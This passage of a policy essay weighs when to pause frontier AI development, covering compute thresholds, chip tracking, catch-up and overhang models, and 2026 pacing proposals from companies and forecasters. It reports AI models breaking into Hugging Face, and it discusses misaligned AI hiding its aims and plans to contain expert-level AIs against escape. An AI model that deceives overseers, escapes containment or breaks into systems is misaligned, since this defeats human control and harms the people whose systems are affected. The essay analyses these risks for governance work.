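- Anyone may train a model with fewer than 10²² operations.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how people use them. Intelligence agencies and police would help find chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

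If each H100 performs roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them need about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and about four years to perform 10²⁴. Somebody who hid a cluster just under this chip limit would therefore need years to exceed the upper training threshold.

Better algorithms would gradually undo this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After 4.2 years at that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²², and the 16 hidden chips could train it in two weeks. A single invention can also cause a sudden drop. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed about sevenfold, roughly two years' progress at once.

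The draft therefore also bans research towards superintelligence, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think the coalition could enforce this ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

In 2025 they believed that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but that further progress would weaken it. Until the research ban takes effect, the computing power needed to reach dangerous capability falls every year. After a three-year delay, it would be 27 times lower. To give the same protection, the coalition would have to lower the upper training threshold to about 4 × 10²² operations and the chip limit from 16 to less than one, so it would be policing individual chips. By then, the chips will also have spread further,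 and governments may have built secret data centres.

Waiting until AI is dangerous also makes a pause harder to enforce. Once somebody has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, limits on training are no longer enough, and inspectors also have to control who runs the model and for what. The same is true of a model that can do AI research, because it could find better algorithms that make up for having fewer chips. A research ban that relies on watching a few thousand experts would also be much weaker if copies of a model could replace them.

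This is a serious problem for people who want to pause late and use AI for safety research. They need highly capable models to keep running throughout the pause, so they need the more invasive controls that MIRI hopes to avoid.

The threefold figure is a historical average, and progress could slow down or speed up. It also describes training, but some recent gains come from letting models reason for longer when people use them, and limits on training don't cover that. The general problem doesn't depend on the exact rate, though. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also expects any fixed limit to go out of date. It suggests that experts regularly revise the limit, using tests to see when models reach the same ability with less computing power. That would help until the limit got so low that it covered ordinary computers.

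### What could make stopping easier

Job losses could turn more of the public against AI, and mass unemployment might create enough political will for a pause to outweigh the companies' interest in profit. But a pause would leave existing models in use, so it wouldn't bring back jobs already lost to them. Unemployed workers might prefer compensation, or limits on what employers can do with AI, to a ban on training stronger models. They would have more reason to support a pause if they thought the next models would make things worse.

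Verification could also get easier. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe eleven mechanisms, from a global registry of chips to hardware that limits computing to a set amount. Some, particularly those that required changes to the chips, were not ready to use in 2025. If they work, inspectors might not have to visit data centres so often. Cheaper monitoring could also keep an agreement workable for longer. In Gan's example of an agreement between two countries, computing power keeps growing during a pause, which makes cheating quicker, so the agreement remains workable for only 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

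This gives governments some reason to wait for better tools. But as research continues, the tools have to find smaller and smaller clusters, so waiting helps only if verification improves faster than algorithms do.

Governments may also move faster once they are alarmed, as the June withdrawal suggests. After the incidents that summer, American lawmakers stepped up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an August article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. Fear can greatly shorten the time needed to build support and may persuade officials to use emergency powers, but it does less to speed up the rest of the work. Inspectors still have to find the chips, and the US and China still have to agree on what counts as cheating. A frightened American government could probably order its own companies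 to stop within days, but it might have to keep them stopped for a year or more before a treaty was ready.

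## Does an early pause waste the lead or store up faster progress?

If the US paused AI development at its own companies and then spent a year negotiating, China could use that year to catch up. Chip factories would keep running during the pause, so companies would resume with far more computing power than they had when they stopped. Both problems get worse the longer the pause lasts. People who favor a later pause argue that an early one creates these problems before there is much to gain.

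### How long the lead would last

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the US is four to eight months ahead of China, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. Mozilla similarly put Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap might grow to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers).

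If the US paused, China would take longer to catch up than the current gap suggests, because it makes much of its progress by copying. Chinese companies distil American models and use algorithms that Americans discovered, and during a pause they would gradually run out of things to copy.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan expresses this as a formula. Suppose a rival closes the gap G at speed a through its own research, and closes a further fraction δ of whatever gap remains each month by copying. It then catches up with a halted leader in

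ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months

Suppose a rival is six months behind and has been keeping pace, with 80% of its progress coming from copying. Then a is 0.2, δ is about 0.13, and catching up takes 12 months. The rival closes the first half of the gap in less than four months and needs more than eight for the rest. A rival that had kept pace without copying would be doing all the research itself, and would catch up in six months.

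The 80% is calculated from a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, not measured. With a four-month lead the share would be 94%, and with an eight-month lead it would be 58%. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore prefer to ask how big the gap would be if the US slowed down. They separate what China can do with its own chips, staff and data from what it gets through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage.

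### Does a lost lead come back?

The usual argument for saving the lead is that a country that uses it up now won't have it near the dangerous capability threshold. This is right if takeoff is about to begin, but if there is time left after the pause, the same formula suggests that much of the lead would return.

In the example, the US is ahead because it does most of the original research. A six-month pause shrinks its lead from six months of progress to about 1.9. But when the US resumes at its old speed, it pulls away again until the gap is wide enough that copying lets the rival match its pace. Three months after the US resumes, its lead is back to 3.2 months, and after a year it is 5.2 months.

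An early pause loses much less of the lead if it ends a year or more before takeoff. If the AI Futures Project's November forecasts are right and AI surpasses the best human researchers in 2027, a pause that began now would leave little time to recover the lead. The lead might never fully return if researchers and investors moved abroad during the pause, or if China used the time to build up its own chip supply.

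Saving the lead doesn't preserve all of it either. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, the leader can pause for up to 12 months at the beginning. If it never pauses, that limit falls to 9.9 months at its lowest point, because growing computing power helps the rival too. Even with a rival racing, the best time for the leader to pause is the start of that takeoff. In a 36-month takeoff, it is month 14.8, less than halfway through.

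### Weak security

The lead is worth less if rivals can steal the leader's models. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined foreign government, so China might get superhuman AI right after the US builds it. If the US paused and used the time to improve security, it might have a bigger lead when it reached superhuman AI than if it had raced. Chinese companies would also have weaker American models to distil and fewer new algorithms to take.

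Less copying also allows a later pause to last longer. In Gan's main scenario, China needs 12 months to catch up. Halving the rate of copying extends that to 14.9 months. Slowing China's own research by a quarter, as stricter chip controls might, extends it to 13.5 months.

Companies could improve security without pausing, and they have good reason to. The argument for an early pause is that models may become worth stealing faster than security improves. This problem is worse for a late pause, because the leader would keep the most valuable model in the world in its data centres for months without improving it. A successful theft in the first week would erase the lead that was supposed to make the pause possible. Saving the lead for a late pause therefore requires much better security by then.

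### When the rival stops too

If the United States and China both pause, the American lead stays the same. The AI Futures Project estimates that an American pause could gain at most about a year unless China also restrained its AI development, while an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades. A limited lead is therefore a much weaker reason to delay an international pause than to delay an American one.

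Gan simulates both kinds of pause from the start of takeoff. The results depend on whether the danger ends when the first country finishes its takeoff, perhaps because it can then protect everyone from the other country's AI.

| | Risk of catastrophe if the danger ends with the first country's takeoff | Risk if it lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
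| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

These percentages again depend on the guessed 75% risk at full speed, so comparing the columns is more useful than relying on the percentages themselves. If China's takeoff would still be dangerous after the American one had ended safely, an American pause does little to reduce the risk to the world as a whole. The risk in that case is also high under the mutual pause, partly because Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as fast.

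The terms of an international agreement can still cause the US to lose its lead. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, points out that Plan A would make AI research public and let China nearly catch up in computing power. The US share of the world's AI computing power would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. If the deal then collapsed, China would be in a much better position to win the race. Davidson thinks this is a serious drawback, but a smaller one than the risk of AI takeover that the plan would remove.

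### Belrose's argument about overhang

A mutual pause doesn't solve the other problem, which is that chips keep improving. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay for the 2023 forum debate, Belrose argued that most proposals would stop AI training but not chip research, which is politically harder to stop because video games and scientific computing use the same hardware. The computing power a given sum buys had been doubling every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would be 16 times greater after ten years of pause and 256 times greater after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, companies could immediately train far stronger models, and AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to correct its mistakes.

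Governments could lift the pause gradually instead. Belrose replied that companies could still use more computing power each year than they would have gained in a normal year, and doubted that governments would manage a careful schedule. As countries outside the pause caught up, political pressure to lift it quickly would grow. So a country that has used up its lead is also likely to restart in a hurry, with all its new chips available.

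Another participant in the debate objected that the pause was meant to put regulation in place before development resumed, and that nobody was proposing to stop for a while and then remove every limit. This answers Belrose if the regulation survives, but a pause that ends because a rival has caught up probably won't end in an orderly way.

On Belrose's figure, a six-month pause makes chips only about 15% better value, so this is mainly an argument against long pauses. Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, also expected a longer pause to cause a bigger jump. But companies also buy more chips every year, so their total computing power grows much faster than value for money. Gan assumes this total doubles every six months. It might grow more slowly during a pause, because companies would have less reason to buy chips they couldn't use for training. If investment collapsed,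 as some opponents fear, the overhang would at least be smaller.

Belrose also thought that AI would improve gradually without a pause. That was reasonable in 2023, but it is harder to defend now that AI is speeding up its own development. Takeoff may be fast even without a pause, though a pause could still make it faster.

### The same pause, early and late

Overhang affects late pauses too, although it is often treated as an objection to pausing early. Extending Gan's takeoff equations backwards gives a rough comparison of the two. Suppose takeoff would begin in two years and last 18 months, and a one-year pause stops all research on making AI more capable. If computing power keeps doubling every six months, research capacity doubles every year, including the year of the pause.

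| | Takeoff begins | Time spent advancing through takeoff | Top-expert-dominating AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | month 24 | 18 months | month 42 |
| Pause now, chips keep growing | month 28 | 16 months | month 43 |
| Pause at the start of takeoff, chips keep growing | month 24 | 11 months | month 47 |
| Pause now, no new chips during the pause | month 36 | 18 months | month 54 |
| Pause at the start of takeoff, no new chips during the pause | month 24 | 18 months | month 54 |

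If the number of chips keeps growing during the pause, pausing for a year now delays takeoff by only about four months, because companies resume with twice the research capacity. By the time AI reaches the level of top experts, they have made up almost all the lost time. A late pause delays reaching that level by longer, about five months, but much of the extra speed comes during takeoff, when mistakes are most dangerous. If the number of chips stays fixed during the pause, either pause causes a full year's delay and takeoff is no faster than before.

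The size of the effect depends on how fast computing power grows. If it doubled only every 2.5 years, the early pause would delay the start of takeoff by about nine months. The 12-month pause in Gan's worked example assumed fixed computing power, so a real pause that let chip production continue would probably achieve less.

The calculation assumes that research on better methods stops. If companies stop only their largest training runs, they also accumulate methods they haven't yet used, which makes the restart faster still.

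### Dry tinder

In his essay, Davidson raises the same worry about Plan A, under which the US and China would hold back AI software from about 2030 while building far more chips. He compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry tinder.

Under Plan A, computing power grows about fivefold a year at first, so by 2033 it is roughly 100 times greater than in 2030. Growth then slows, but computing power increases roughly another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times the computing power makes takeoff about five times faster. By that estimate, takeoff would be about 25 times (5 × 5) faster than in 2030 if the deal failed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it failed in 2040.

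In August, Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a milder guess, that ten times the computing power makes takeoff about three times faster. Gan's equations use almost the same ratio. The table applies each estimate to a takeoff that would have lasted a year in 2030.

| Deal fails in | Computing power compared with 2030 | Takeoff, if tenfold computing power makes it 5 times faster | Takeoff, if 3 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
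| 2033 | 100 times | two weeks | six weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | four or five days |

The shortest takeoff times are hard to believe. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to produce results, take time however many chips a company has. But even a six-week takeoff would leave governments almost no time to react.

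Unused algorithms could build up during a pause, as chips could. Under Plan A, companies publish new algorithms, and an international body decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all the banned ones at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to try this, and each would have a reason to break the deal first if it suspected another of cheating.

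How much this matters depends on how dangerous takeoff would have been without the deal. Davidson notes that if takeoff was 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster can't make things much worse. If the risk was only 10% because a shortage of chips would have kept takeoff slow, the extra chips could make things a lot worse.

The AI Futures Project's answer is to make the new data centres easy to destroy. The US and China would each have kill switches for the other's data centres, so that if the deal broke down, the world would go back to roughly the number of chips it had at the start. Forethought doubts that this would work. Inspectors might need days to confirm a violation, and takeoff could be over by then. The threat to use the kill switches might also not be believable, because a government that used them would probably lose its own data centres too, along with much of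 an economy that had come to depend on them.

### Limiting chips instead

Davidson leans towards the opposite approach, which is to stop building chips and let software improve slowly. If the agreement failed, there would then be much less computing power available to fuel rapid progress. He isn't sure this would be safer overall. With less computing power, developers may have to move sooner from large models that reason in words people can read to more efficient designs whose reasoning nobody can follow. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do.

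His best argument is that a government can start with few chips and allow more later, but once companies have built thousands of data centres, it would find it very hard to make them tear any down.

This matters even more for people who want to pause now, because their pause would probably have to last longer and more chips would pile up. In the illustration above, faster progress afterward cancels most of the delay unless chip production stops too. Limits on chip production would be politically harder to enact, because they would also slow the spread of existing AI.

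### Why a mutual pause gets harder to keep

Growing computing power also makes cheating quicker, which is why the agreement in Gan's example stops working after 18.9 months. In the example, a leader and a follower agree to stop making AI more capable for 36 months while continuing safety research. Both prefer this to a race, but each would do even better by secretly advancing while the other complied.

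Gan gives these outcomes made-up values for each country: 2.5 for a mutual pause, 1 for a race, and 3.2 for cheating successfully. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts and both get the value of a race. With a probability p of being caught in time, cheating doesn't pay if

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which holds when p is at least 32%.

"In time" means before the follower overtakes the leader's frozen models. Overtaking them would take 12 months at first, but less as the follower gains computing power, so inspectors have to find violations faster to keep the same 32% chance. Faster inspection costs more, and neither country will pay more than 1.5, its gain from a pause compared with a race.

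| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to overtake | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9, although the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until the example ends at month 31.8, when the pause is due to finish before a cheat could overtake. If the leader needs two months to restart after an alarm, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the cost passes 1.5 at month 10.9.

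The agreement also depends on one country being clearly behind. A follower that was six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader could overtake it in 4.4 months. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement then wouldn't work even at the start.

Gan chose the values and costs behind these dates for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. The 32% is only enough to make cheating not worth the risk, and a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. But being overtaken for a while may not be as bad as the example assumes. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out the whole 36 months while the follower cheated still reached top-expert-dominating AI first, because it was so much better at research.

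### Starting early and lasting long

Gan's pause begins at the start of takeoff. An earlier pause would have an extra margin of safety against cheating, because a country that secretly overtook today's models would still have some way to go before its AI was dangerous. During a late pause, a country that cheated successfully could go straight into takeoff.

But that margin shrinks as well, and people who want to stop now often want to stop for decades. A pause that long would need limits on chips, or monitoring that got cheaper faster than cheating got easier. In Gan's equations, the follower's catch-up time shrinks only because its computing power grows, so freezing the number of chips on both sides would keep that time constant. In reality, secret improvements in algorithms would still shorten it, though more slowly. According to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the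 AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a complete shutdown but doesn't recommend one, partly because it expects the agreement to be unstable.

Lifland wants the US to pause first and negotiate afterwards, but each month it pauses alone reduces the lead it would later need to respond to cheating. In Gan's example, an agreement requires the follower to be at least 6.9 months from overtaking the leader. The leader starts 12 months ahead, so it has about five months to reach a deal, or eight and a half if monitoring costs half as much. After the earlier moratoria, it took at least 14 months to establish lasting rules.

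## Can preparation or gradual slowing replace the choice?

Because lasting agreements take a long time to reach, some people want to build the tools for a pause first and leave its date open. Others want to slow development gradually, so that nobody has to choose a single moment to stop. Both ideas gained wide support inside the AI companies in 2026.

### A request for the option

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed the Pacing the Frontier letter on 28 July 2026. The signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Society, they wrote, "may need the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately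 pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, or say what would show that it was time to do so.

This helps explain why so many people signed. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one, could sign the same letter as his colleague Micah Carroll, who thought the world might urgently want an indefinite ban in the near future. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz, the blogger behind thezvi, reprints a first-day estimate that the signatories included almost 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz thinks many of them would not have signed a more strongly worded letter.

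Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter decent by the standards of 2024, but said he would have written that society may "need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, somebody would close it immediately.

### Promises that depend on everyone else

In early June, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. It expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other frontier developers did the same "in a verifiable manner". The headline of Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026) overstates this position.

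Nobody can yet verify that AI developers have slowed or paused. Anthropic noted that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that earlier arms control regimes took decades to build. "We don't have that long," it added. One company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mainly change which company leads.

OpenAI endorsed the July letter with a condition, saying that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate development so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement". It was just as vague about timing in 2023, and the signatories of that year's open letter replied that the point was now. On 29 July, Sam Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

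Some older promises depended less on competitors. Bernie Sanders's August letter, which thezvi reprints, quotes Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build bigger models outstripped its ability to follow its safety procedures. Anthropic could have met that condition by itself. The 2026 condition requires rival companies in several countries to slow down too, using tools that don't exist yet, so a company can keep such a promise without ever slowing down.

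Companies could agree on limits among themselves before any treaty. In early September the legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on the leading companies to set up a shared pacing framework immediately, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Competition law may be an obstacle, because it restricts agreements between rivals. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond suggested using the Defense Production Act to create a narrow exemption that would let companies share safety practices and coordinate delays. Such a deal would remove one of the companies' main reasons for racing, though it would not cover China.

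### Amodei's case for pacing

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for mandatory outside testing and for government power to block dangerous releases. He thought stronger measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, but wrote, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

Three months later, Amodei had changed his mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development considerably since about the summer, and that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Two days later, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders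 join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies had joined the call.

Amodei still thinks that pausing in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of the time could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Tom Davidson similarly thinks a pause just after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing. But Amodei thinks the productive period has now begun, and calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

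Amodei wants companies to keep training models but to take long enough to make each one safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. His plan has three parts, which need not happen strictly in order: evaluators embedded in every frontier company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first. In his November essay, he proposed legislation that would also include a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over the building of its successors.

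Anthropic's delays have been much shorter than a year or two. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, though no incident had forced it to. Amodei called this very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It may well be a commercial sacrifice, but by Lifland's estimate such a delay postpones dangerous capability by only days. Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a frontier model for capability research. It would have to do so for 26 models in a row to gain a year, even if all its research stopped each time, and older models can continue the research during the wait.

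Pacing might still allow AI to improve faster than it does today. Ball expects a temporary slowdown to a rate much faster than the current one. If AI is about to improve ten times as fast as it does now, holding it to three times today's speed would be a big restriction. But it would not replace a pause for people who think today's speed is already too dangerous.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to a more basic assumption, Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. If careful companies can't make superintelligence safe with the methods they have, approaching it in an orderly way only postpones the disaster.

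### Plan A as a timetable

*AI 2040: Plan A* combines preparation, pacing and a late pause. The AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan describes a world in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Accounts differ on how long the pause lasts. Semafor describes a pause of "a couple of years". The Kokotajlo interview in Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describes a cautious decade before superintelligence. Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the countries stop in the mid-2030s and spend about ten years on alignment and other problems. But he also says superintelligence arrives in 2040.

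The scenario slows AI development first and pauses it later. After the deal, the two countries set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together, so AI keeps improving through the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s, they pause by holding the ceiling at roughly the level of top human experts. The scenario ends the pause after about five years, but that date is not a commitment. Kokotajlo says the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment, and Alexander would accept waiting until 2100 if trustworthy AIs advised it.

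The authors have several reasons for stopping at the level of top experts:

- **People could still contain such AIs.** Guards would search everyone who entered or left the data centres, and the connections to the outside would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. Alexander writes that none of this would work on a true superintelligence.
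- **Today's alignment methods might still partly work,** because these AIs would not be very different from current ones.
- **The AIs could do the research.** Kokotajlo doubts that humans alone would solve alignment in a decade. He thinks a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, might do it in a few years.

Kokotajlo thinks a few months would not be enough, because a clever misaligned AI could hide its aims until it no longer needed to. Developers might also have to stop and start over several times on the way to superintelligence.

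The authors don't want to wait for many decades either. Alexander expects any agreement to decay, and cites New START, the US-Russia nuclear arms treaty that expired in 2026. He also reports the group's estimate that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips. A government that used these chips in a secret project could reach an intelligence explosion in somewhat more than ten years. Better chips and algorithms would also make cheating easier to hide.

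The authors put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. The timetable already looks late. In Gan's summary, the deal comes in 2029, but by November 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland both expected AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027. If they are right, either the deal has to come much sooner or somebody has to slow down before it. Kokotajlo now favours regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules.

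### The stricter Plan S

The scenario also includes a stricter alternative, Plan S. Supporters of one version hope to delay superintelligence by more than 25 years. In the discussion below the announcement, one author called it a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

One argument for restricting research is that letting it continue could make inspecting data centres pointless. A commenter worried that somebody would publish a learning algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI. Plan A makes AI research public, which helps outsiders check it but would also spread such a discovery. The commenter wanted to restrict what researchers can publish and, ideally, to close the companies. Another participant pointed out that if inspectors told both governments about the algorithm, each could run it without the other knowing.

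Plan S also needs a use for the extra decades, since AI would not do most of the safety research. One supporter suggested making people more intelligent, so that wiser generations could decide what to build. The author replied that greatly raising most people's intelligence would take at least 40 years, and that some of the enhanced people might build superintelligence faster. Better public reasoning, or a rule that developers must prove their AI is safe, might help sooner.

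Plan S makes most sense to people who doubt that anyone can contain a billion expert-level AIs or check their work, and Plan A to people who doubt that a prohibition would last for decades. Both plans need an agreement that does not exist. The authors have so far recommended Plan A.

### When the forecasters would start

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described four ways for the US to slow its own companies. The numbers are examples.

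| Rule | What companies would have to do | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Full pause | Stop improving models, for example by using all their chips to serve customers | They could store up data and more efficient methods for later |
| Minimum shares | Use at least 70% of their chips to serve customers and 25% for safety research | Slows progress most at low capability |
| Older models only | Do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors have to recognise AI research |
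| Limit on risk | Stay below a set level of risk, such as 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors | Companies will put pressure on the assessors |

The group thinks the government could start with the pause as a stopgap and move to the more complicated rules as it became able to enforce them. Under the second rule, companies would publish almost everything they did with the safety chips. A company that secretly used those chips to make AI more capable would be paying for research that its competitors got free.

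The group was confident that hard pacing should begin by roughly the Automated Coder milestone. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone then ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some members thought starting hard pacing immediately would clearly be good on balance, while others thought it would be neutral or weakly good. They disagreed partly because they expected the milestone at different times. They all wanted the government to try out moderate pacing right away.

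They also argued that waiting is unreliable because a government that plans to act when AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone may change its mind, or people may not agree that AI has reached it until AI has passed more dangerous milestones.

The group also wrote that hard pacing should begin immediately if the Automated Coder was very near. The earlier dates the group gave in November therefore strengthen the case for starting now.

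### Slowing the wrong months

Limiting research to a fixed share of a company's chips adds most of the extra time while AI is still fairly weak, though it sounds like an even slowdown. The group calls this "the opposite of what we want" and would rather have the time late in takeoff, when moving too fast is more dangerous and AI can help more with safety and governance.

Gan's 18-month takeoff shows how this happens. Gan assumes that companies begin with half their chips on capability research. Suppose a rule cuts this to a tenth, which is roughly the effect the group expects from its minimum shares, counting the capability progress that safety research would also produce. In Gan's equations, research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so this fivefold cut makes research about 2.2 times slower.

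| Chips allowed for capability research | Months to the halfway point | Months from there to top-expert-dominating AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half throughout | 15.1 | 2.9 | 18.0 |
| A tenth throughout | 24.5 | 3.7 | 28.2 |
| Half until the halfway point, then 1.7% | 15.1 | 12.0 | 27.1 |

The fixed limit adds about ten months, but more than nine of them come before the halfway point. This is partly because the first half takes much longer even without the limit. Companies also keep buying chips during the delay, so by the second half, a tenth of their chips is a lot of computing power.

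The last row takes about as long overall but adds all the time to the second half. To achieve this, the government would have to recognise the halfway point, impose a much harsher limit at once, and enforce it just when AI is most valuable. Such a precise cut is unlikely. A more practical rule might start with a mild limit and tighten it as test scores rise, and the group suggests adjusting the shares this way.

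Extra time late in takeoff is also not clearly safer. Like Bostrom's late pause, it makes sense only if companies can control nearly superhuman AI. The group acknowledges that weak security is a reason to prefer extra time at lower capability.

### If-then rules

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposed a version of pacing that would start only if a danger appeared. The government would identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

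A rule limiting an explosion in AI progress could appeal to people who disagree about the future. Those who expect progress to stay gradual can accept the limit because, if they are right, it would not restrict anything. IFP therefore favours preparations that would be useful anyway, such as better cybersecurity and a larger budget for the government's AI testing centre. Even after crossing a threshold, AI might improve much faster than it does today.

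The weak point in IFP's approach is that it leaves the thresholds to later analysis and lists as an open question how long policymakers have to decide. Choosing a trigger is at least as hard as choosing a date because, as already discussed, it is hard to locate dangerous capability. A government that prepares an if-then rule without specifying its condition has postponed the disagreement about timing until there is less time to settle it.

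### Does preparing make a stop more likely?

A pessimist can object that preparation never ends, because somebody can always say that the monitoring needs another year. The companies with the most to lose from a pause will also be among those advising on whether the monitoring is ready. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Neither the July letter nor the companies' conditional statements settle these points. Meanwhile, executives can support slower development in principle without slowing it at their own companies.

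Alexander reports that the verification technology for Plan A would take one to two years to get ready. If takeoff begins in 2027, inspectors might get their equipment too late.

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require its own companies to slow down today, with essentially no further preparation. If this is right, the tools don't always have to come first, and the main obstacle to a national pause is a lack of political will.

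Supporters of preparation have a better case for an international pause. The AI Futures Project expects that, without good ways to check how countries use their chips, the US and China might each have to switch off most of them. That would cut off many of the AI services people use now, and few governments would choose it. If engineers had already developed equipment that lets chips run existing models but not train new ones, both countries could stop training and keep those services running. Preparation makes such a pause less disruptive, so governments should be more willing to agree to it.

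Supporters can also argue that the July letter did not make people complacent. In the following weeks, Sanders told the companies to pause, the state legislators asked for a pacing framework immediately, and Amodei went from warning against getting ahead of ourselves to asking for a slowdown. Kokotajlo became more hopeful that people would choose wisely, largely because of the letter. The Hugging Face break-in probably did more than the letter to change people's minds, so this is only weak evidence that asking for preparation builds support. But it is some evidence against the fear that a modest request would satisfy everyone and end the discussion.

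People can prepare for an international pause while asking for a national one, and Kokotajlo's plan to regulate at home first does roughly this. But politicians might treat the preparation as a reason to put off everything else. That would be harder under a law that takes effect on a fixed date, or when someone outside the companies judges that a named trigger has been met.

Trying out moderate pacing would help too. The AI Futures Project suggests first requiring companies to use 5–20% of their computing power for published safety research. This would slow AI only a little, but it would give officials practice at inspecting companies and set a precedent for limiting how companies use their chips. Plans and research on monitoring can't provide either. The requirement would also test political will early. A government that won't impose a 5% requirement now is unlikely to order a complete stop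 during takeoff, unless something frightens it first.
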